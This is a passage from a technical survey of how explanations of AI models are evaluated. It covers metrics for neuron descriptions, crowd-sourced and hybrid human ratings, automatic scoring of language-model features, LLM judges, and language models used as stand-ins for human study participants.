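Raters who see only the three pets will agree that "animal" fits every photo. To reject it, they would also need to see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo and learn that the neuron stays inactive for that animal. Precision has the opposite weakness, because "dog" gets a perfect score even though the neuron also activates for cats. Some researchers test a description by generating new images from it, but a generator prompted with "dog" produces no cats, so this test also fails to show that the description is too narrow.

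Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 metrics for these faults. They started from the inputs that a correct description applies to, then either removed half at random or added an equal number of random inputs. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve reliably did so. Recall never fell when the description became too broad.

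Even correlation can mislead if the texts are badly chosen. Researchers who study language models often calculate it on a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and a few random ones. Suppose a neuron activates for 10 texts out of 1,000, while its description fits those 10 and 10 others. A random sample of 25 texts has a 78% chance of including none of the 10 others, and the description then looks perfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested whether each neuron activated on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. The descriptions had scored well on mixed samples of this kind, but their F1 scores on the new test were fairly low, possibly for this reason.

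Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outscored every wrong one, correlation over all inputs scored 0.88 and recall scored 0.67. Correlation on the mixed sample scored no higher than recall.

### Choosing what the raters see

Correlation over all inputs is therefore a better target for a human study, but a much more expensive one. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation for image $i$, $c_i$ is the probability that the described concept is present, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over $n$ images, then

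$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i, \qquad \bar a_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}, \quad \bar c_i = \frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

A program supplies every $a_i$, but people have to supply the $c_i$. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task showed 15 images and asked the rater to select those containing, for example, a ground beetle. A task cost six cents, or 0.4 cents per image. At that rate, having three people label all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost $600 for a single description.

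A random subset takes less work but is usually useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none.

The researchers' solution is importance sampling, which means drawing the informative images more often and correcting for it afterwards. The most informative images are those where $\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$ is far from zero, such as an image of a beetle with a very high activation. Since nobody knows $c_i$ before the study, the researchers estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They draw images with probability

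$$q_i = 0.8\,q_i^{\text{SigLIP}} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{n}, \qquad q_i^{\text{SigLIP}} \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\text{SigLIP}}|$$

Each image then gets a weight of $(1/n)/q_i$. An image 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts for one fiftieth as much, so the overrepresented beetles don't inflate the result. The random part of the mixture ensures that every image can be drawn and that no weight exceeds 5.

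Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a test with 180 images per neuron, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but stayed at 27% for concepts it detected little better than chance. Importance sampling therefore helps least with the concepts that most need human labels because an automatic score would be unreliable.

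### Pooling unreliable votes

When a concept such as "beetle" is rare, even a small error rate among raters produces more false reports of it than correct ones. In the first version of their study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared raters' answers with the dataset's labels and estimated the error rate at 13%.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show a beetle and three people judge each image. Exactly two people will say they see a beetle in about 3 of the 10 beetle images and about 44 of the other 990. So when exactly two say they see a beetle, the chance that the image shows one is only 3 in 47, or about 6%. When all three do, the chance is about 75%.

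The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

For the final version, the researchers repeated the check with ten neurons instead of five and found an error rate of 23%. They also raised $\beta$ from 1% to 5%.

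| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | 13% error, 1% of images | 23% error, 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 | Absent | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | Present | 6% | 15% |
| 3 | Present | 75% | 66% |

A majority vote treats two and three yes votes as equally good evidence, whereas the formula gives unanimous votes several times the weight.

The example exaggerates the practical benefit. Importance sampling mostly shows raters images that probably contain the concept, so a starting probability of 1% or 5% is too low for those images. In the first version, using the same $\beta$ for every image was only slightly better than a majority vote.

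Most of the saving came from setting $\beta$ to SigLIP's estimate for each image. With an error rate of 23%, two yes votes out of three give a probability of 77% if SigLIP's estimate was 50%, but only 0.3% if it was 0.1%. Fewer people need to vote because SigLIP's estimate supplies some of the evidence, so the results don't come from human judgement alone. The researchers call this a hybrid evaluation.

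The first version reported that importance sampling cut costs by a factor of 30 and pooling by a further factor of 5, reducing the cost for 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720. The final version reports factors of 13 and 3, which reduce the cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The final figures are more trustworthy because the check behind them used twice as many neurons and twice as many images per neuron. The larger sums are estimates of what random samples and majority votes would have cost for the same accuracy. That accuracy is modest, as the researchers expect the estimated correlations to be off by 20 to 25% on average.

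### Which descriptions were best

The final study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods described every neuron, and three people judged 180 images for each description.

CLIP-Dissect chooses descriptions using CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP. INVERT chooses among the dataset's class labels. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description from the most strongly activating images. MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments, such as editing an image to see how the activation changes. Linear Explanations fits a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, to the whole range of activations, but the researchers limited it to one concept for this study.

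The table shows average correlations. The "SigLIP" score is fully automatic because SigLIP replaces the raters. "People" uses the same $\beta$ for all images, and "Both" uses SigLIP's estimates.

| Method | ResNet: SigLIP | ResNet: People | ResNet: Both | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: People | ViT: Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | .241 | .126 | .180 | .297 | .102 | .245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .190 | .102 | .136 | .185 | .093 | .157 |
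| INVERT | .187 | .098 | .147 | .134 | .064 | .117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .153 | .101 | .118 | .105 | .069 | .090 |
| MAIA | .140 | .088 | .099 | .150 | .056 | .126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to explain weak activations as well as strong ones. The two methods based on language models tended to produce overly specific descriptions, and their quality varied more. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot look for in a photo.

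But the size of Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on how the descriptions are judged. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so a score that relies on SigLIP may favour it. On ViT, its lead is .088 with SigLIP's estimates and .009 without them. When only human judgements were used, the lead was not statistically significant on either network, though Linear Explanations significantly beat the other three methods.

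The human results support the automatic score's choice of the best two methods on ViT, but not its ranking of the rest. The first version reports that people and the automatic score both ranked the methods in a stable order, and takes this as a sign that the automatic score is reliable. In that version, people alone ranked the ViT methods in the same order as SigLIP. In the final ViT results, SigLIP alone and the hybrid score give identical rankings, which is unsurprising since both use SigLIP. People alone give the same top two but reverse the order of the last three. The scores of those three methods are so close that the reversal may be chance.

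Linear Explanations also did best in a separate test without raters. The researchers used the descriptions to look for ResNet neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. The neurons found through Linear Explanations were the best classifiers on all three datasets tested, though on one the margin over CLIP-Dissect was only .001.

All the methods did poorly in absolute terms. A correlation of .245 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors lower the human scores, but the automatic scores are not much higher. One cause of the low scores is that the methods were limited to one concept per neuron. When Linear Explanations could combine several, its automatic score on ResNet rose from .241 to .377. Some neurons fit a short description well. One in ViT, which seems to activate only for Alpine ibex and mountain goats, had a correlation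 above .5.

The final version also estimates when human ratings are worth paying for. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, or as 100 ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. The researchers therefore recommend the automatic score for budgets under 100 ratings, the hybrid for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings alone above that. These thresholds come from ImageNet classes chosen partly for being unambiguous, and the thresholds for a description like "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" are unknown.

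Better raters might also change the results. In the main study, agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of .27 for ResNet and .19 for ViT. For the ten neurons used to check the method, kappa was .40 among the raters and .77 among three of the paper's authors who labelled images for the same neurons. The researchers suggest recruiting experts for descriptions that require specialist knowledge, since pooling votes can correct careless ones but can't supply knowledge that none of the raters has.

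### Tests without a description

A bad score can mean that the description is poor or that the neuron has no simple meaning. Earlier experiments avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that activated one unit of an image network very strongly or very weakly. Participants then saw two new photos and chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly.

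The experiment compared ordinary photos as reference images with the synthetic, strongly activating images that researchers often use instead of a phrase to describe a unit. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photos and 82% with synthetic images, and they were faster and more confident with photos. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73% for photos and 65% for synthetic images.

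A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photos and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also made little difference whether the units were random or hand-picked for being easy to interpret. The advantage may come partly from the new images also being photos, which makes visual matching easier.

These results show that people can learn something about a unit without words, but 92% is close to an upper limit because Borowski and colleagues chose new photos with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible. A participant who wrongly thinks that a dog unit detects animals will still choose a dog over a car. The test therefore misses much the same errors as showing raters only the strongest inputs, unless some of the weakly activating photos are near misses.

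*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used this kind of experiment to compare many image networks. Larger models, larger training datasets, and newer architectures or training schemes did not make individual units easier for people to understand. The researchers conclude that units will not become interpretable as a by-product of better performance, so designers have to aim for interpretability directly.

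*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes the same argument for skipping the description when evaluating SAE features. If one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict activations, the score mixes the quality of the description with the quality of the feature. The paper instead uses intruder detection, in which a judge finds the example that does not belong with the others. People and language models can both do this task, so their answers are easy to compare. The method suits a researcher choosing between autoencoders, but someone who has to rely on a written description still needs to test that description.

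### Automatic scoring of language-model features

In recent work on language models, other language models do most of the scoring. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the three usual tasks:

- in simulation, the scorer reads the description and predicts the feature's activation for every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations
- in detection, it decides whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage
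- in fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

Detection and fuzzing include passages where the feature is inactive, so, unlike the usual human test, they can penalise a description for being too broad. But Chen found that a program could often get the right answers without reading the description. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In 91% of its activating examples, the most strongly activating token was in the middle of the passage. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of .979 on 500 random features, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached .838.

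Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, partly by inferring its version. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random, the rule's accuracy would be .880. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached an accuracy of .969.

This finding means that a high fuzzing score is not by itself evidence of a good description, though it does not prove that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen proposes reporting the best score possible without the description and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features. On passages cut at random places, one commercial model's simulation score was .331 with the right descriptions and .013 with shuffled ones, so it was evidently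 using the descriptions. Studies with human raters could use the same control by giving some raters another neuron's description.

The choice of inactive passages matters as much as their layout. Random passages seldom distinguish the description "dog" from "animal", because few of them mention any animal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, in which the tested feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Its descriptions also draw on examples from the whole range of activations, and two language models test each other's descriptions so that neither scores its own.

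People have a much smaller role in judging descriptions of a network's internal parts. In *From Input to Output* (2026), one language model both wrote and judged the descriptions. For the human check, two of the researchers rated the same descriptions without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. The scores were hidden because a rater who knows a description scored well may look for reasons to agree. Two experts can probably judge technical descriptions better than anonymous online workers, but they also know which result would support their own paper.

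Human and language-model raters who see only inputs and activations cannot determine whether a feature affects the model's output. A feature may activate on every mention of dogs without affecting what the model writes about them. Huang and colleagues therefore add a test that intervenes on the neuron to check whether the described concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron. A person can judge whether the text has changed as the description implies, but only after someone has changed the activation and run the model again.

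## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Language models already score most descriptions of neurons, and researchers now use them in place of people in other evaluations. A simulated participant is a language model that does the task a person would have done. For the wolf classifier, it could study some photos with explanations and then predict the classifier's output for new photos. An LLM judge instead rates the explanation, for instance by giving a saliency map 6 out of 7 for clarity.

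Researchers can check a simulated participant's predictions against the classifier's output, but they have no comparable right answer for a judge's rating. Even very accurate predictions from a simulated participant are evidence about people only if people would respond to the explanations in a similar way.

Language models are attractive as stand-ins for human participants mainly because they are cheap. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran simulated participants in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. They regard this as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for those studies.

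### When a simulated ranking matches the human one

A developer choosing between two explanations needs to know which one helps people more, but doesn't need their exact scores. Kenny and colleagues point out that a simulation can get every score wrong and still rank the explanations correctly.

Let $\mu_H(A)$ be people's average score with explanation A and $\mu_M(A)$ the simulated average. The simulation's error is $\epsilon(A) = \mu_M(A) - \mu_H(A)$. If people do better with A than with B, the simulation gives the same order whenever

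$$|\epsilon(A) - \epsilon(B)| < \mu_H(A) - \mu_H(B)$$

The difference between the two errors must be smaller than the human gap. Suppose people decide correctly 70% of the time with A and 64% with B, a gap of 6 points. The table shows three possible simulations.

| Simulated score, A | Simulated score, B | Error, A | Error, B | Difference in errors | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | +20 | +21 | 1 | Right |
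| 90% | 92% | +20 | +28 | 8 | Wrong |
| 98% | 84% | +28 | +20 | 8 | Right, but the gap is 14 points |

In the top row, errors of 20 points don't change the ranking because they are nearly equal. The bottom row doesn't meet the condition, but its ranking is still correct because the larger error happens to favour the better explanation. Meeting the condition is therefore enough for a correct ranking but not necessary.

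A researcher can't check the condition for a new explanation without testing it on people, because the errors depend on the human scores. Researchers can sometimes guess whether people's scores for two explanations will differ widely. Kenny and colleagues restrict their argument to clearly different types of explanation, such as comparing a counterfactual explanation with none. But many researchers want to compare much more similar explanations, such as those from two attribution methods with similar maps. People's scores for these will probably be close, so a small difference in errors can reverse their ranking.

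A simulation can also hide a real benefit if the task is too easy for the language model. Suppose that people classify 60% of texts correctly without an explanation and 70% with one, while the language model classifies 97% correctly either way. The model overestimates human accuracy by 37 points without the explanation and by 27 points with it. This 10-point difference in error cancels the 10-point benefit to people, so the simulation shows no benefit.

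### Five human studies and 14 language models

Kenny and colleagues compared the responses of 14 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen, with the results of five published studies. They had to rebuild much of the material because some of the originals were lost or unavailable.

In the teaching study, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol from examples with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or no explanations. Language models have probably learned the standard formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers gave them an invented rule with unnamed features. In the reliance study, people judged incomes with LIME scores or similar cases. In the model improvement study, healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to change a model's training data. The simulated participants made five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier by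 changing its training data.

The other two studies measured intentions. In one, users of a film recommender were given one of several explanations for a recommendation and rated how likely they were to see the film. In the other, rejected loan applicants rated how willing they were to carry out a plan that would get the loan approved.

The table shows the rank correlation between each model's results and the human reference, averaged over the 14 models. A value of −1 would mean a reversed ranking.

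| Study | What it ranks | Average | Lowest and highest | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3 conditions | .71 | −.50 to 1.00 | 13 |
| Reliance | 3 conditions | .67 | .50 to 1.00 | 14 |
| Model improvement | 3 dashboards | .57 | −.50 to 1.00 | 12 |
| Film recommendations | 6 explanations | .76 | .41 to .90 | 14 |
| Loan plans | 200 plans, by cost | .51 | .15 to .76 | 14 |

The correlation with the human order averages .65 overall, and the average for every model is positive. But three of the studies rank only three conditions each, which allows six possible orders. The correlations of these orders with the human order are 1, .5, .5, −.5, −.5 and −1, so a random order gives a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

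In these three studies, the models did better than random orders would. Of the 42 correlations, 39 are positive and 18 are perfect, compared with about 21 and 7 expected by chance. However, the 42 results aren't independent, because all the models worked on the same rebuilt materials and were trained on similar kinds of text. If the models all tend to respond to a set of materials in the same way, there are effectively only three observations, and all three would be positive by chance one time in eight.

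The human rankings are also uncertain. In the teaching study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, so repeating the study with new participants could easily change the order. Kenny and colleagues treat the published order as fixed, and their confidence intervals reflect only how much a model's own answers vary. They also find that 100 simulated responses are usually enough to reproduce about 93% of the comparisons in a model's full results. Collecting more responses makes the simulated ranking more stable but no closer to the human one.

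Another problem with the teaching simulation is that models in the counterfactual condition had ten labelled cases to learn from, while those in the other conditions had five. They saw five examples plus a changed version of each with its new label. The extra data could explain why so many models did best with counterfactuals.

The film study ranks six explanations, but it is a weaker test than that number suggests because five of the human averages lie between 4.93 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while the sixth is 3.94. Putting that explanation last and ordering the other five at random would give a correlation of about .43 on average. The models reached .76, which is clearly better, so they also got some of the order among the other five right.

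The loan result measures whether models prefer plans that require smaller changes, not whether they agree with people. The original study found that people were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. Kenny and colleagues used different applicants and plans, and found that the models also preferred smaller changes. But the size of the change is only moderately related to people's willingness, and a model that always preferred the smaller change would score a perfect 1, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model responds more like a person.

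Kenny and colleagues left two analyses out of the main results. One was a second reliance task, in which the models had to identify a person's profession from a short biography. The models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. The other measured how demanding a loan plan was by the number of changes it required, which treats reducing a loan by 1 mark the same as reducing it by 1,000. Both exclusions are sensible, but the researchers made at least the one about loans after seeing the results, so .65 may be somewhat optimistic.

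The results are a poor guide to which language model to use. Kenny and colleagues recommend OpenAI and Qwen models, and GPT-5 mini has the highest average correlation (.88, against .71 for the larger GPT-5). That lead comes from two studies in which GPT-5 ranked one pair of neighbouring conditions in the wrong order. In a study with three conditions, one such swap lowers the correlation by .5 and a model's overall average by .1.

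An analysis of when the models succeeded is more useful. The researchers took 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies and counted how many models put each pair in the same order as the human participants. More models got the order right when the difference in the human results was larger, with a correlation of .54. Many of the pairs share a condition, so they provide less evidence than 26 separate comparisons would, but the result is what the condition on errors predicts. Simulated participants can probably detect large differences between very different explanations, but there is little reason yet to trust them to rank explanations that perform similarly.

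### What a judge can see

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations of predictions from tabular data on eight qualities: simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, help in calibrating trust, help in deciding what to do, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method called DiCE. The model rated each explanation while playing four roles in turn, as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. This produced over 17,000 sets of ratings.

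For comparison, the researchers recruited 48 adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The paper does not report their jobs or their experience with AI. All of them rated explanations of a single case, a prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main comparison covers four explanations, one from SHAP and one from DiCE for each of two models. Each explanation was rated on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings. The judge's averages had a rank correlation of .693 with the participants' averages.

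That figure mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Across all text explanations without a chart, the judge's average score was 5.70 out of 7 for clarity and 2.89 for help in deciding what to do. If people also tend to find explanations clearer than they are helpful, a judge that gave every explanation the same eight scores could still correlate well with them, despite being useless for choosing between explanations.

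A researcher making that choice needs a separate correlation for each quality. These range from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −.894 for help in deciding what to do, where the judge nearly reversed the human order. Each correlation is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge. The agreement of .693 is therefore very weak evidence of whether the judge can pick the explanation people would prefer.

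The comparison with human ratings doesn't test the assumed roles either, because the researchers first averaged the judge's ratings over all four. As an end user, the judge rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than it did as a developer. The lower ratings may reflect the prompt, which described an end user as someone with no technical background who wants a clear, simple explanation. Real end users may well also find SHAP scores harder to understand than developers do.

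The ratings of faithfulness are the hardest to defend. The judge had to rate how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning, but it could not run the model. It received the explanation, the name of the method, the type of model, the prediction and some of the customer's data.

The judge could still make an informed guess from the labels. SHAP explanations scored 2.23 points higher for faithfulness than LIME explanations, and explanations of logistic regression scored 0.81 points higher than those of a neural network. These ratings may reflect reasonable opinions about methods and models in general, but they don't show whether a particular explanation is correct. DiCE's counterfactuals scored 1.65 points below SHAP, although anyone with access to the model can easily verify a counterfactual. A simple test would be to replace SHAP's attribution scores with random numbers and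 leave the name "SHAP" in the prompt. If the rating stayed high, the judge would be rating the method's reputation.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the judge's faithfulness ratings with a measurement made on the model, which, much like a deletion score, removes features in order of their claimed importance and records how far the output moves. The correlation between the two was −.127 overall and −.004 for classification tasks. The ratings correlated strongly, at up to .749, with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input. The researchers concede that this may only mean that SHAP was both more stable and better rated than LIME. Stability is also different from faithfulness, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable even if it misrepresents the model.

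Across the four explanations, the judge's faithfulness ratings correlated with people's at .80. Neither the judge nor the participants could see inside the model, so their agreement reflects a shared impression of the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

Ratings may also depend on which model is used as the judge. On overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at .673 with those of Claude Opus 4.7, but only at .183 with those of Mistral Small 4, a smaller open model. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was −.015.

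Language models are more credible judges when they can see the evidence. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had language models classify photos from a few labelled examples and explain their answers. A separate model scored the explanations on nine qualities, such as whether every claim is visible in the photo and whether the text is free of repetition. Three researchers also scored 192 of the cases, and their average scores correlated with the judging model's above .60 for six of the nine qualities.

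The judge had the photo but not the labelled examples. It could check a claim such as "the petals are yellow", but had to use general knowledge to decide whether yellow petals distinguish one flower from the others. The nine qualities do not include faithfulness, so the judge could rightly accept that the petals are yellow even if the classifier's answer depended on the leaves.

### Predictors that already know the task

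Simulated participants avoid some of these problems because researchers can mark their answers. But they can get the right answers without using the explanation.

*ConSim* runs such an experiment with concept-based explanations. Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies by profession. A language model first reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each profession. It then studies 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs, and sometimes with the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new biographies without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the biographies. Of the methods Poché and colleagues compared, non-negative matrix factorisation produced the most useful concepts. It splits the classifier's internal activity into parts that add together without cancelling.

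*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by a team including some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with other classifiers and a different language model as the simulated participant. It found broadly the same ranking of methods, but the ranking was based on very small differences. For three of the four language models tested, concept explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, all the explanations lowered it.

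The reason appears to be that the simulated participants mostly solve the task themselves. On several datasets, they predicted over 70% of the classifier's outputs from the task description and the class names alone, without seeing a single output or explanation. Because the classifier is wrong on half of the cases, a participant that always gives the true label scores 50%. If $a$ is the share of the classifier's right outputs that the participant predicts, and $b$ the share of its errors, then

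$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,b = 0.7$$

Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $b$ must be at least 0.4, so the participant predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes while knowing nothing about the classifier. Presumably a biography that misleads one language model tends to mislead another in the same way. Balancing right and wrong cases, the usual protection against prior knowledge, fails when the predictor and the classifier make the same mistakes.

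The same tendency lowered scores on film reviews. The class names alone were enough for every simulated participant to identify a review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the selected reviews, they predicted its output only 45% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Telling one of the models to imitate the classifier, even where their answers differed, generally lowered that model's scores across the datasets.

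The quality of the explanation hardly mattered. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist", yet both scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the task was hard to solve directly because the classes, such as anger and annoyance, were easy to confuse.

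*ConSim* includes a version meant to prevent this, which replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 0". The simulated participant then has to work out what each class is from the examples and explanations. This creates a different shortcut, known as label leakage, in which an explanation can score well by revealing the hidden names. *ConSim* constructs a baseline to demonstrate this, whose only concept for each class is the class's own name. It "explains" Class 0 with the word "surgeon", which tells the reader nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

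This empty explanation scored on average 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points. Hiding the names had made the experiment a test of how well an explanation reveals them. Real methods can benefit from the same effect, since "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" reveals the class almost as clearly.

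All the simulated participants in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use explanations better. But larger models also solve more tasks without help. The models Kenny and colleagues tested were mostly much stronger, and biographies were too easy for them as well.

### Explanations that help or mislead a strong predictor

Harder prediction tasks leave more room for explanations to have an effect. Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation for models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Some were verbalised attributions (attribution scores put into words), such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Others were reasons the models wrote themselves. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows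 how many percentage points the explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy, averaged over three models.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quotes the most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Quotes the most influential words | −0.3 |
| A language model rewrites the attributions fluently | +2.1 |
| The model's reason, written after its answer | +3.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | +21.5 |

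The fluent rewriting helped much less than the stiff template with the quoted sentence, so an evaluation that rewarded fluent prose might have chosen the less helpful explanation. But these results only show what GPT-5 mini can use. A language model processes the whole passage even when an explanation points to one sentence, while a hurried person may read only that sentence. In Bansal and colleagues' study, some people who judged reviews with an AI's help used its highlights to read faster, a benefit that simulated accuracy scores would not measure.

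The results also depend on the kind of simulation. Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the answers of the larger ones, with or without explanations as extra training data. Reasoning written before the answer helped in this test too, but the gains from verbalised attributions did not carry over reliably. They leave open how closely either test matches human readers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave strong predictors a more demanding task. As predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation in which a language model had behaved unexpectedly and estimated the probability that a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers made such edits to test possible causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from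 "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The predictor could also use one of three tools that turn the model's internal activity into words, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools' outputs changed the predictors' answers. Some improved them, for instance by revealing that a model had memorised something, but others misled the predictor, and overall the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever whether one caused the other. For one tool, an LLM judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the rest, the predictor had to guess the causal link from ideas that appeared close together.

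This failure matters to anyone who wants AI agents to investigate other models with these tools, but it is weaker evidence about whether the tools help people. Claude Opus 4.8 can infer a lot from the conversation alone, so a tool only helps it by revealing something less obvious. A person who understands the conversation less well might gain more from the same output, or be misled more often.

### Right direction, wrong size

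A simulation may correctly show that an explanation helps but be badly wrong about how much. The clearest warning so far comes from an experiment on news headlines, not explanations. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw an AI's verdict on each headline, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". For every human rating, the researchers gave three language models the same headline, any verdict the person had seen, and a short description of the person. They then ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated ratings.

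Seeing the AI's verdicts had a statistically significant effect on the ratings given by people and by all three models. For people the effect was tiny, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2. People also rated headlines that favoured their own political side about half a point higher than headlines favouring the other side. This gap was 86% as large in GPT-5.2's ratings and 36% as large in Gemma's, and Llama's ratings showed no gap.

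GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures, and the other two models are much smaller, so better models may reduce the problem. But this result comes from one task, and researchers could tell that GPT-5.2 did well only by comparing it with the human data.

Hoq and Weninger also cite large replications of psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor. Over-reliance is an interaction because explanations can make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. A simulated participant that gets the average effect right could still miss the drop in accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is the change a hospital would worry about most.

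For explanations, the best direct comparison is Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, in which self-explanations made two language models much better at predicting GPT-4 but barely helped the 28 volunteers. A developer who relied on the models' results would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

### Checks on the simulation, and a pilot with people

Some of these failures are easy to detect. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including many of the classifier's errors, choosing new or difficult tasks that the simulated participant can't easily solve by itself, and adding a baseline that only leaks the labels. If that baseline scores highest, the ranking of the real methods means little. The paper also recommends using several language models, running enough repetitions for stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. It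 favours stronger models, but those need harder tasks, or they will answer from prior knowledge.

Kenny and colleagues add that every comparison needs a condition without explanations, and that researchers should average results over several wordings of the prompt. Wording mattered little in their small test. After another model replaced one to five words in each prompt with synonyms, GPT-5 mini's most common answer changed for only 2 of 150 combinations of question and condition. Larger changes, such as a different description of the participant, could matter more.

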